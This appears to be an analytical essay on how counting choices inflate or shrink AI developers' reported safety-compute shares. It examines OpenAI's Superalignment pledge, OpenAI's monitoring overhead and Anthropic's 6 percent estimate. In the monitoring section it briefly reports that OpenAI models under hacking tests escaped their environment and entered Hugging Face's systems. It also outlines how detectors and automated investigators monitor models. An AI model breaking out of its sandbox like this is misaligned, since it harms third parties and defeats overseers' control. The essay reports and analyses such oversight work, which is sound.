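# How definitional choices shape the numbers AI developers report about their safety efforts

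## How a reported safety figure is put together

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish figures about their safety work. They report what share of their compute (the processing capacity that trains and runs AI models) goes to safety research, which models they tested for dangerous abilities, how much of their AI agents' activity a monitoring system reads, how often their safeguards fail, and how many incidents they had. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, names the largest of these developers as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. The industry has no common rules for these figures, so each developer decides what to count, what to divide by and which period to cover. Those decisions can make a figure several times larger or smaller.

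The figures appear in several kinds of document. A system card accompanies a model's release and reports its tests and safeguards. A risk report assesses how likely a company's models, taken together, are to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, has parts on definitions, unreleased models and the monitoring of internal use. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, a web page on the company's voluntary commitments, and its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), a yearly self-assessment, are written for the general public. Securities filings are written for investors. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted in October that Anthropic had filed an S-1, the registration statement a company submits before it sells shares to the US public. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

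Where a company publishes a figure matters because a false figure carries more liability in some places than in others. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to check that companies have moved compute away from making models more capable. It recommends that companies first disclose their compute in the SB 53 framework, then move as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial filings. Much of what the public has so far came through less formal channels. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic published three measurements in a blog post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and said it planned to have outside evaluators monitor them. It said it aimed to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical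 metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

### Inputs, activities and results

Input figures measure the money, staff and compute a company puts in. OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20 percent of its compute was an input figure. Activity figures measure what people and machines do, such as the number of tests they run or the share of agents' actions that a monitor checks. Result figures measure what happened, such as the share of attacks that got past a safeguard. Anthropic's September measurements include an input, compute allocation, and an activity, the oversight of agents. The remaining measurement, how much AI research AI itself performs, concerns the pace of development more than safety.

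An input figure, such as the compute used for safety research, cannot show that a model is safe, because the research may fail or the models may become dangerous faster than the research advances. Safety's share of compute can also change while the amount of safety work stays the same. If a company doubles its capabilities research (work to make models more able) and leaves its safety team unchanged, the safety share falls. The share also falls if a new method lets the safety team run the same experiments on half the chips, even though that is an improvement.

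One advantage of inputs is that outsiders can check them. Anthropic gave this as a reason for reporting compute, which it called "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley). Chips leave records of who used them and for how long. Results are much closer to what people want to know, but they depend heavily on the test. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found that several frontier models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on a safety benchmark under ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when testers tried to break its safeguards. The survey also found that nearly all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but few do so for responsible-AI benchmarks.

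### What counts as safety

Anyone who calculates a safety share must make seven choices: what counts as safety (the numerator), what total to divide by (the denominator), the unit, the reporting boundary (which teams, models and platforms the figure covers), the time window, how to count work that serves both safety and another purpose, and who classifies the work.

The numerator is the hardest part to determine because AI safety research has no agreed definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), faced this problem when it set out to count safety papers for its Research Almanac, an online tool that tracks trends in AI research. It found no authoritative journal, no single category in the leading repositories and no accepted standard for which papers to include. It therefore wrote its own definition,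 which covers research that aims to make AI systems do their intended jobs in real-world use "with minimal adverse side effects".

ETO's count of AI safety articles includes work on robustness to unusual or hostile inputs, explainability, alignment with human intentions, undesired bias, monitoring, testing where a system is used, and user training. It usually excludes research agendas, most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, and the use of AI against problems in other fields, such as crime. A paper on methods for making AI systems adhere to utilitarian values would probably count, while a paper arguing that utilitarianism is the better moral theory probably would not. The count also excludes work on general accuracy improvements, although accuracy is related to robustness. ETO leaves out articles whose relevance is unclear, which lowers the count.

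Applying the definition took further choices. CSET staff labelled articles by hand over several rounds. ETO then wrote rough automatic rules, based on keywords and clues such as publication year, and kept those that were correct for at least 74 percent of the articles they flagged. ETO used the labels from these rules to train a classifier, which sorted every English-language AI article in the database. The Almanac's numbers therefore come from a model that approximates how people applied a definition ETO calls "broad by design", and ETO asks readers to treat them as estimates.

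The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) covers research into the most probable ways AI could cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, and into the kinds of research that could reduce that risk. A paper on racial bias in credit scoring can qualify under ETO's definition but would be unlikely to qualify under this one. However, the institute counts a paper that lists technical problems and argues that solving them would reduce existential risk, whereas ETO ordinarily excludes research agendas. Because each definition includes work that the other leaves out, scaling a count made under one does not give the count under the other. The dispute over the term "AI safety" is older than the current figures. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, reported the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint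 that one name now covers both "having AIs not kill everyone" and fair lending by banks.

### The other choices

The denominator can be all the compute a developer uses or only what it uses for research, and it can leave out idle chips. Epoch AI also distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, since some developers rent most of theirs. Dean and Larsen's proposal includes a sample disclosure in which the same use of compute can give a safety share of anywhere from 4 to 11 percent, depending on what is counted. In the sample, capabilities research takes 64 percent of all compute, research with minimal effect on capabilities takes 4 percent, and safeguard classifiers (models that check for misuse while another model is in use) take another 4 percent. The rest serves customers or sits idle. If all the research with minimal effect on capabilities counts as safety research,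 which is a generous assumption, safety gets 4 percent of all compute but 5.9 percent of research compute. Adding the safeguard classifiers to both the safety and research totals raises the share to 11 percent.

The choice of unit can change the ranking of companies as well as the size of the number. Compute has to be converted to a common measure before anyone can add it up, because an hour on one type of chip is not equivalent to an hour on another. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their conversion ratios. Outsiders cannot see chip logs, so they count publications instead. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* does this by collecting the titles of each laboratory's research outputs. It warns readers to discount the gap it found between Google DeepMind and both OpenAI and Anthropic, because adding a paper to an index is not the same as putting a post on a company's front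 page. A company that publishes its safety findings but keeps its capabilities methods secret will also look more devoted to safety by this count than its chip logs would suggest.

People tend to notice the limits of what a safety report covers only when something turns up outside them. Anthropic's first risk report, from February 2026, rated the risk from its models as very low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company later acknowledged that this report "did not consider our human feedback platforms", where contractors converse with its models, "as a risk surface". Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still raised the February rating from very low to low, and said the discovery made it more likely that other such gaps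 exist that it doesn't know about.

The reported safety share depends on the period measured because compute use is uneven. The share will be small in a week when a large training run occupies most of the chips, and it may be much larger the next week. Anthropic's estimate that safety takes 6 percent of its research compute covers 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Dean and Larsen imagine a disclosure every two weeks, which would at least show how much the share varies.

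A person or an AI model then has to decide which work counts as safety. In the publication count just described, an AI model read only the titles and gave each one a probability of being about safety. The authors then rounded each probability to yes or no, so a title at 45 percent was left out and one at 55 percent counted in full. Company staff know far more about their projects than a title reveals, but they have a stake in the answer, and their estimates can also be poor for other reasons. The independent evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's February report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and concluded that a survey on model use gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the framing of the survey and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

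### The arithmetic of mixed-purpose work

A good deal of AI research makes a model both safer and more capable. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, can teach it to refuse dangerous requests and also to follow ordinary instructions better. The effect of counting or not counting such work fits in one formula:

reported share = (P + m × M) / D

P is the work a developer does only for safety, M is the mixed-purpose work, and D is the denominator. If the developer counts a fraction m of the mixed-purpose work as safety, the reported share is (P + mM)/D. Since m can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the share lies between P/D and (P + M)/D.

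A hypothetical developer uses 1,000 units of compute on research in a quarter, including 40 on pure safety work and 160 on mixed-purpose work. If m is the fraction of mixed-purpose work counted as safety, the safety share is 4 percent when m = 0, 12 percent when m = 0.5, and 20 percent when m = 1. If the developer also uses 1,500 units to serve customers and includes them in the total, the range falls to 1.6 to 8 percent. The developer could therefore publish 1.6 percent or 20 percent from the same accurate logs.

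A larger denominator shrinks every version of the figure in the same proportion. The choice of m can change the figure by up to M/D, here 16 percentage points of research compute, and the highest figure is 1 + M/P times the lowest, here five times. To judge how much a published share depends on the choice of m, readers need to know M, which a single percentage does not show.

Dean and Larsen in effect set m at 0. They count any compute that improves capabilities as capabilities compute, even if the work also improves safety. This suits their aim of stopping a company from continuing capabilities research under another name during a slowdown, though they accept that the line is hard to define precisely. A developer that wants to describe its whole safety effort could argue just as reasonably for a higher m, since leaving out the mixed work would hide some of what makes its models safer.

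### Honest choices, hidden choices and gaming

A flattering definition is still an honest choice if the developer states it, gives a reason for it and applies it throughout. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out a similar test in guidance printed in the Federal Register (2020). It said that it would generally expect a company that reports a performance metric to investors to define it clearly, explain the calculation, and say why the metric is useful and how managers use it. The guidance concerns measures such as monthly active users, sales per square foot and the number of data breaches. A safety share in a company filing would raise the same questions, but the guidance does not cover blog posts.

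If a developer doesn't disclose a definitional choice, readers can't tell the 4 percent company from the 20 percent one. The developer may have had a good reason for the choice without publishing that reason. Disclosure has declined recently. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on what they reveal, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Compute was among the major gaps in disclosure.

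A choice that changes between reports can create the appearance of a trend where none exists. If the invented developer used m = 0 one year and m = 0.5 the next, its safety share would triple while its researchers did the same work. Companies have legitimate reasons to change a method, and the new one may well be better. The Commission asks them to consider disclosing what changed, why, and how it affects both current and earlier figures. If the change is significant enough, it also asks them to consider recalculating the earlier figures to match. Anthropic's correction of its February risk rating was a similar restatement, though of a judgement rather than a percentage.

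Gaming a reported figure means improving it without improving what it is meant to measure. Changing a definition can do this. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the British government set a target of 100,000 tests a day. According to *How to Read Numbers*, by Tom and David Chivers, the target at first meant tests carried out and later meant the capacity to carry them out, and when the government announced success, the number of useful tests was far lower than the number it reported.

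The general principle is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". The British economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower point in a 1975 paper, reprinted as Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*, about the troubled experience of a new approach to monetary policy that the UK authorities had adopted in 1971. He wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording. The familiar version comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 article on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who took the idea from the writer Keith Hoskin.

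Dean and Larsen expect that compute disclosures could go wrong "without explicit deception". They worry most about compute outside the company and capabilities work that ends up in the wrong category. In the formula, moving capabilities work to someone else's chips shrinks D, and counting a borderline project as safety work enlarges P. Either change raises the safety share, and each decision can look reasonable to the person who makes it.

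Outsiders can be unable to tell a good number from a gamed one. Bevan and Hood's *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* lists four situations that neither government nor the public can tell apart when an organisation reports that it has met its target. Performance may be good everywhere. It may be good where it is measured but unacceptable elsewhere as a result. The organisation may have met the target without achieving its purpose. Or it may have missed the target and used ambiguity to conceal this. For a developer that had promised a fifth of its research compute to safety, the first would be a well-run programme, the second a well-funded safety team at a company that neglects to monitor its agents, the third a large budget spent on experiments that teach little, and the fourth a share of 4 percent reported as 20 percent by setting m to 1.

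## OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company gave the work four years and put its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, in charge. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) includes two versions of a promise to provide compute. In the opening paragraph, after mentioning the new team, OpenAI says it is dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it adds "over the next four years" after "secured to date", gives the purpose as aligning superintelligence in general, and says it expects "many teams to contribute". The announcement does not include the total compute secured, a unit or a schedule.

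In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview recorded soon afterwards, Filan (2023) asked why the figure was 20 percent and not 5 or 80. Leike answered that OpenAI wanted a number large enough to show it was serious. He said people could doubt that the company would manage a much larger one while still training frontier models. The team also wanted that much compute because it planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research itself, and running more copies of it would take more chips.

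The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI told the 25 or so people who remained that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere. Half a dozen people familiar with the team then told Kahn (2024), for the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that it never received close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said the team drew on the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

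Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares. When Leike resigned, he wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned, but one said it went back to the team's first days.

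In a July 2024 letter, five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to give 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research and, if not, what the real percentage was. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI was upholding the promise, which he said ran over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He also wrote that OpenAI had always meant the pledge for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman repeated this the next day in a post reproduced in LatestLY's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Announces Safety Updates*. Neither man's answer on the pledge included the amount of compute used so far.

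The only published estimate of the team's actual share comes from the New Yorker's April 2026 investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Semafor covered in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes the passage on Superalignment. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told the magazine that the team actually got between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and by the magazine's account she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

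The 1 to 2 percent figure is an estimate by four unnamed insiders, with no stated period or unit. Its denominator also differs from the one in the Fortune report. Kahn's sources compared the team's allocation with the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The New Yorker's sources compared it with the company's compute, which presumably means what the company was running while the team existed. Both accounts put the team far below 20 percent and fit Leike's public complaint, so it is hard to believe that the team itself got close to that share. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise can mean several things.

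### How much compute the pledge covered

"Secured" could mean only the chips OpenAI already had, or it could include chips on order. In both of the long interviews he gave that summer, to Filan and to Wiblin, another podcast host, Leike said it covered everything OpenAI had access to plus everything it had placed purchase orders for. The pledge was therefore larger than a fifth of the machines running in July 2023, possibly much larger, but only OpenAI and its suppliers know how much was on order. Farrow and Marantz valued the promised compute at potentially more than a billion dollars, which would put the value of all the secured compute above five billion.

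Leike's definition leaves out the compute that cloud companies such as Microsoft use to run OpenAI's models for their own customers. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for that compute, according to Epoch AI. A developer may be unable to move such compute to research, so counting it as "secured" would increase the amount promised without giving a safety team any more that it could use.

The larger ambiguity is whether OpenAI promised part of a fixed stock of compute or a continuing share of all the compute it would ever have. "To date" suggests a fixed stock. But the next words, "over the next four years", could describe either when OpenAI would dedicate the compute or when it would secure it. The South China Morning Post reported the pledge as 20 percent of the compute power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", omitting "to date". Wiblin described it to his listeners as 20 percent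 of the company's computational resources, and the senators used nearly the same words a year later.

Leike did not encourage people to read the pledge as a share of OpenAI's future compute. When Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep the proportion as new chips arrived, he said it depended on how things went. The team might need much less than 20 percent, or might need more and have to ask for it. Wiblin passed on a sceptical listener's question about whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in capabilities much more than in alignment. He added, crediting "some people", that 20 percent of the compute secured so far could end up small beside a growing total. Leike replied that the pledge should be compared with earlier spending on alignment, which it would multiply by much more than three, and not with spending on capabilities. That is a fair reason to pledge a fixed amount, since a research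 team needs a certain amount of compute for its experiments whatever the rest of the company does, but it is less reassuring to someone who thinks that safety work has to keep pace with the models.

A hypothetical example shows how much the readings differ. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute in the first year after its pledge and triples its use each year, to 300, 900 and then 2,700 units, for a total of 4,000 over four years. Tripling is plausible, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's committed spending on compute for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

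| What the company promised | Units owed over four years | Share of four years' use |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of the first year's 100 units, once | 20 | 0.5 percent |
| 20 percent of the first year's machines, in every year | 80 | 2 percent |
| 20 percent of a stock that includes 600 units already on order for later years | 140 | 3.5 percent |
| 20 percent of whatever it uses each year | 800 | 20 percent |

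The largest promise in the table is forty times the smallest, and "20 percent" accurately describes each. The gap depends heavily on how much compute the company had already ordered. If it had contracted for all 4,000 units when it made the pledge, a fifth of the stock and a continuing fifth would both be 800 units. The real figures also suggest a wide gap. One billion dollars, the New Yorker's lower bound for the pledge, is 2 percent of what OpenAI committed to spend on compute in 2026 alone, while a continuing 20 percent share would be $10 billion for that year.

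The pledge also had no schedule. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year, or a variable amount, perhaps 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. With the example's stock of 100 units, the team would get 20 units, 5 units, or 1 to 2 units in its first year. The New Yorker's estimate of 1 to 2 percent roughly matches the early years of the slowest schedule, so a low early share does not by itself prove that OpenAI had abandoned the plan.

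There was a respectable case for using the compute late in the four-year period. Leike told Wiblin that none of the team's existing methods was ready to run at scale, and he told Filan that the team still had a lot of work to do to figure out how to use the compute wisely. An automated researcher would need most of its chips once it existed. But this does not explain why executives turned down the team's requests for compute it already wanted to use. According to one of Kahn's sources, the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. In May 2024, with more than three of the four years left, OpenAI disbanded the team that would have used much of that compute later.

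### Whose work, and on which chips

In 2024, OpenAI argued that the pledge's reporting boundary was the whole company, so one team's share of compute could not show that OpenAI had broken it. Statements from 2023 partly support this. The announcement already mentioned many teams, and Leike told Wiblin, ten months before the team ended, that the compute was for solving the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". He imagined that Superalignment might develop a method and another group, better at running things at scale, would then use much of the compute. Farrow and Marantz describe the pledge as a promise to the team, which is narrower than what OpenAI wrote.

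But the 2024 version covers more work than the original. In 2023 OpenAI pledged the compute to superintelligence alignment, and the same announcement said the new team's work was in addition to existing efforts on the safety of products like ChatGPT and on misuse, bias and disinformation. A year later Altman's phrase was "safety efforts across the entire company", which includes those existing efforts. This added a large amount of work. The Superalignment team had about 20 people, while Leike told Filan that aligning OpenAI's current models, once the job of half of his earlier team, had become a project of probably more than a hundred people and perhaps several hundred.

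Much of that product work is mixed-purpose. Leike, for instance, credited training on people's ratings with making models "a lot more commercially valuable". In the formula given earlier, (P + m × M) / D, a pledge to superintelligence alignment counts only a small P in the numerator, while a pledge to safety efforts in general also counts a large M and lets OpenAI choose m. A company could reach 20 percent that way without buying any chips for the Superalignment researchers.

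The complaint about old hardware raises the problem of units again. Suppose that half of a company's 100 chips are new and do three times as much work per hour as the old ones. A safety team with 20 of the old chips has 20 percent of the chips but only 10 percent of the computing power. The New Yorker's sources did not specify which kind of share their figure of 1 to 2 percent measured. If they were counting chips or hours, the researcher's description implies that the share of computing power was even lower. A pledge of compute "secured to date" also becomes less useful over time, since by 2027 most of what OpenAI had or had ordered in July 2023 will be old hardware. OpenAI could avoid this by converting the pledge into operations or money and fulfilling it with current chips, but it has not published a conversion.

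### The two readings against the original words

The 2023 text supports OpenAI on the amount. It promised a fifth of the compute secured to date, which is a fixed stock, and Leike explained it that way within weeks, long before anyone accused the company of breaking its word. Critics who measure OpenAI against 20 percent of its present compute are holding it to a promise it did not make. Their mistake is understandable, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described the promise in nearly the same terms. Kwon's letter kept the phrase "had secured", but Altman dropped it in his post and promised at least 20 percent of "the computing resources". The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* then reported a pledge of at least 20 percent of the company's computing resources. By that time such paraphrases had been appearing for a year, and Altman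 could have corrected them in a sentence.

The announcement's wording does not fit either side's account of the compute's purpose well. The compute was never for the Superalignment team alone, so the team's share alone does not show whether OpenAI kept its promise. But the announcement called that team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" on the problem. If the team received 1 or 2 percent, other teams would have had to use several times as much compute on superintelligence alignment for the company to be on course for 20 percent at an even pace. OpenAI has not shown that they did. Saying that the compute was always for safety in general does not show how much went to superintelligence alignment.

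The four years end in July 2027, so until then OpenAI can say that it still has time, which is literally true. Murati's reported remark is the most damaging evidence against OpenAI because it concerns what the company intended, not how fast it was using compute. If a senior executive thought the commitment had never been realistic, generous readings of the schedule are irrelevant. However, the remark is public only through the magazine's reporting, and OpenAI could answer it by publishing the chip-hours it has so far used on aligning superintelligence, as a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023.

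### The 20 percent spent on monitoring

In August 2026 OpenAI published another 20 percent figure, this time for monitoring its own research. A month earlier, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills had escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI responded by extending the monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this takes extra compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference is running a model to produce output, which happens during some kinds of training as well as in everyday use.

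The compute overhead has two main parts. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the fragment of text a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use much more compute to examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI says the overhead varies substantially by type of work. One would expect this, since work that is flagged more often needs more investigation.

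This 20 percent is measured against only the compute used for the monitored work, chiefly training and testing in which OpenAI's strongest models use tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that the company did not say what share of its total compute this work uses. If a company uses 100 units of compute and monitors 10 of them, the monitoring adds 2 units, about 2 percent of the total of 102. If it monitors 50, the monitoring adds 10 units, or 9 percent of 110. If it monitors all 100, the monitoring adds 20 units, just under 17 percent of 120, so an overhead of 20 percent can never amount to 20 percent of all compute. Anthropic's 6 percent, which EconoTimes reported, is a share of research compute and cannot be compared with either of OpenAI's figures without conversion.

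The two 20 percent figures also cover different work and grow in different ways. The 2023 pledge was a budget for research on an unsolved problem. Monitoring is a running cost of using existing models, and it rises with the amount of work monitored, so a company that doubles its training runs will roughly double its spending on monitoring without becoming more careful.

This monitoring would plausibly count towards the pledge under Altman's 2024 wording, but not under the 2023 wording, except perhaps where it served research on aligning superintelligence. In the invented example, the company uses 2,700 units of compute in the fourth year. If it monitored a tenth of that at a 20 percent overhead, the monitoring would take 54 units, more than twice the 20 it must provide under the reading of its promise that requires the least. By combining the narrowest definition of compute with the widest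 definition of safety, the company could keep a pledge to solve superintelligence alignment without doing any research on it.

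## Anthropic's estimate that safety takes 6 percent of research compute

Anthropic published the estimate on 17 September 2026 in its blog post on three measurements of AI development. In the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety research. Unlike OpenAI's 2023 pledge, this figure describes compute already used.

The post came days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Wheatley reported that Anthropic detailed its methods so that other developers could take the same measurements. An agreement between developers might one day set compute shares. EconoTimes mentions two of Anthropic's examples: reserving compute for safety work and limiting the share available to AI research agents. Anthropic probably divided by research compute with such an agreement in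 mind, because a slowdown would restrict the work that produces the next model, and most of the compute that serves customers is not used for that work.

### What Anthropic left out

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, Anthropic called the 6 percent a conservative estimate because the figure excludes work that advances both safety and capabilities, as well as the separate compute that runs its safeguard classifiers. In the formula (P + m × M) / D, Anthropic set m at 0 and reported P/D, the bottom of the range.

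A count that included mixed-purpose work and the classifiers would give a higher figure, but neither IT之家 nor EconoTimes reports how much compute they used. Suppose research took 100 units of compute that week, 6 of them purely for safety. If another 10 of the 100 units went to mixed-purpose work, counting them all as safety would raise the share to 16 percent. With 30 mixed-purpose units, it would be 36 percent. If the classifiers used 5 units outside the research total, adding only those to the 6 safety units and to the total would give 11 units out of 105, or 10.5 percent.

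Setting m at 0 makes a company's number easier for outsiders to trust, because the company can't raise the share by finding some safety benefit in a capabilities project. It would have to argue that the project does nothing for capabilities, which is harder to defend. There is also a reasonable case for leaving out the classifiers, since they run while people use the models and the compute they need rises with use, not with research. But they protect models that people are using now, and someone who wanted to know Anthropic's total spending on safety would include them.

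The word "conservative" applies only to the numerator, the compute counted as safety work. The denominator is research compute, so if research were half of all the compute Anthropic used that week, the 6 percent would be 3 percent of the total.

IT之家 gives much more detail on how Anthropic sorted research tasks than on how it sorted compute. To measure how much research AI performs, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude, its AI model, then investigated how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude evaluator rated how far AI had automated it. For the compute figure, IT之家 reports the two exclusions but doesn't explain who decided which jobs were safety research or how they handled borderline ones.

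Anthropic presents its numbers as a snapshot and expects them to shift if developers coordinate on a slower pace. One week of data cannot show a trend, because a single large training run can change the share. Anthropic's research was also changing quickly. By its own index, Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's AI research work in February 2026 and about 26 percent in August. The July figure may already have been out of date when Anthropic published it in September.

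### Two readings of the 12 percent

Anthropic gave a second compute figure for the same week, about 12 percent, and press accounts disagree about what it measures. IT之家 reported it as safety's share of the compute used for AI research that AI itself carries out. EconoTimes reported it as AI-driven research's share of all Anthropic's research compute, in which case it doesn't measure safety work.

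Only the IT之家 version gives safety's share of AI-driven research compute. Suppose again that research compute totals 100 units, with 6 for safety. If EconoTimes is right, AI-driven research used 12 units, and any number of the 6 safety units might be among them. If IT之家 is right, AI-driven research used an unknown amount, of which 12 percent was for safety. That amount cannot be more than 50 units, because 12 percent of 50 is 6. If it was 25 units, safety took 3 of them and 3 of the remaining 75, which is 4 percent. Safety's share of compute would then be three times as large in AI-driven research as in the rest of Anthropic's research.

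That result would be striking and rather reassuring. The EconoTimes version instead describes the share of its research compute that Anthropic has turned over to AI, and someone worried about safety might well want that share to be lower.

EconoTimes is probably right, because its figures match the two policies that Anthropic discussed. In its version, 6 percent is the current value of the share a developer might reserve for safety, and 12 percent is the current value of the share it might limit for AI research agents. The IT之家 version matches neither policy. IT之家 also published its report within a day of the disclosure and had to translate "AI-driven AI research" into Chinese, which is easy to get wrong. The 26 percent from Anthropic's index doesn't help settle which version is right, because it is a share of research work, not compute, and it describes August.

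The mistake is easy to make because "AI-driven research" can be either the thing measured or the group within which something else is measured. A summary can switch from one to the other and still read smoothly, with the number unchanged.

The EconoTimes headline keeps the words "AI Research Compute", but a reader might easily drop "research" and shorten the claim to "6 percent of Anthropic's compute". If research took 68 percent of all compute, as in Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure, safety's share of the total would be 4.1 percent, so the shortened claim would overstate it by almost half. People changed OpenAI's pledge in a similar way when they repeated it without "to date".

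### One set of accounts, six safety shares

Dean and Larsen's sample, which the AI Futures Project published in November 2026, shows what readers could calculate from a fuller disclosure. Of 100 units of compute, 19 serve customers, 2 serve customers in ways that later feed into training, 4 run safeguard classifiers, 64 go to capabilities research, 4 go to other research and 7 sit idle. Dean and Larsen define the 2 units as part of the compute that serves customers, but the figures add up to 100 only if those 2 units are separate from the 19.

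The sample is an illustration and does not come from Anthropic. In the sample, other research takes 5.9 percent of research compute, which is close to Anthropic's 6 percent, but this similarity does not justify using the sample's remaining figures to fill gaps in Anthropic's.

| What counts as safety | Divided by | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other research | All compute | 4 / 100 | 4.0 percent |
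| Other research | Compute in use | 4 / 93 | 4.3 percent |
| Other research | All research | 4 / 68 | 5.9 percent |
| Other research and classifiers | All compute | 8 / 100 | 8.0 percent |
| Other research and classifiers | Compute in use | 8 / 93 | 8.6 percent |
| Other research and classifiers | Research and classifiers | 8 / 72 | 11.1 percent |

Leaving out idle chips makes little difference because only 7 percent of chips are idle. The classifiers matter most, since they take as much compute as all the other safety research. Anyone who adds them to the numerator must also add them to the research total. Otherwise the result is 8/68, or 11.8 percent, which counts the classifiers as safety research but leaves them out of the total. Counting the 2 units that feed into training as capabilities research has a small effect, raising the research total to 70 and lowering the safety share from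 5.9 percent to 5.7 percent.

Dean and Larsen also show the same company after a slowdown. Capabilities research has fallen from 64 units to 19. Other research and the classifiers have each grown from 4 units to 11, and most of the rest of the freed compute has gone to customers. Other research is now 11 percent of all compute, a little under three times its earlier share. But it is 37 percent of research compute, more than six times its earlier share, because total research compute has fallen from 68 units to 30.

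Part of that increase would happen without any new safety work. If the company made the same cut to capabilities research and left other research at 4 units, other research would be 4 out of 23 units, or 17 percent of research compute. The share would roughly triple while the safety researchers ran the same experiments. Anthropic proposed its measurements with a slowdown in mind, and a slowdown alone could raise its safety share a great deal. The higher share reflects a real change for someone who mainly wants capabilities research to slow down, but the amount of compute is more useful for judging whether safety research has grown.

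A small safety share is also very sensitive to classification errors. Suppose that 2 of the 64 units of capabilities research belong under other research. Correcting the mistake lowers the capabilities share of research only slightly, from 94 to 91 percent, but raises the share of other research by half, from 5.9 to 8.8 percent.

Recent proposals for classifying compute accept errors of this kind because they aim to restrain capabilities research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather label harmless work as capabilities than let work that speeds up AI progress go unlabeled. They stress that their definition is an imperfect measure of what improves capabilities. They note that classifying everything an AI company does as capabilities work would satisfy their requirements, but they prefer a narrower definition,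 partly so that companies can use their remaining compute to improve safety.

A count that leans this way will tend to understate safety research. But not all research outside the capabilities category is safety research, because Westover and Sheffield also exclude some narrow product development from capabilities. If the 4 units of other research in the sample included 1 unit of such work, safety would account for 3 of the 68 research units, or 4.4 percent. A good rule for limiting capabilities research can therefore produce a poor estimate of safety research.

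### Spending, chip-hours and operations

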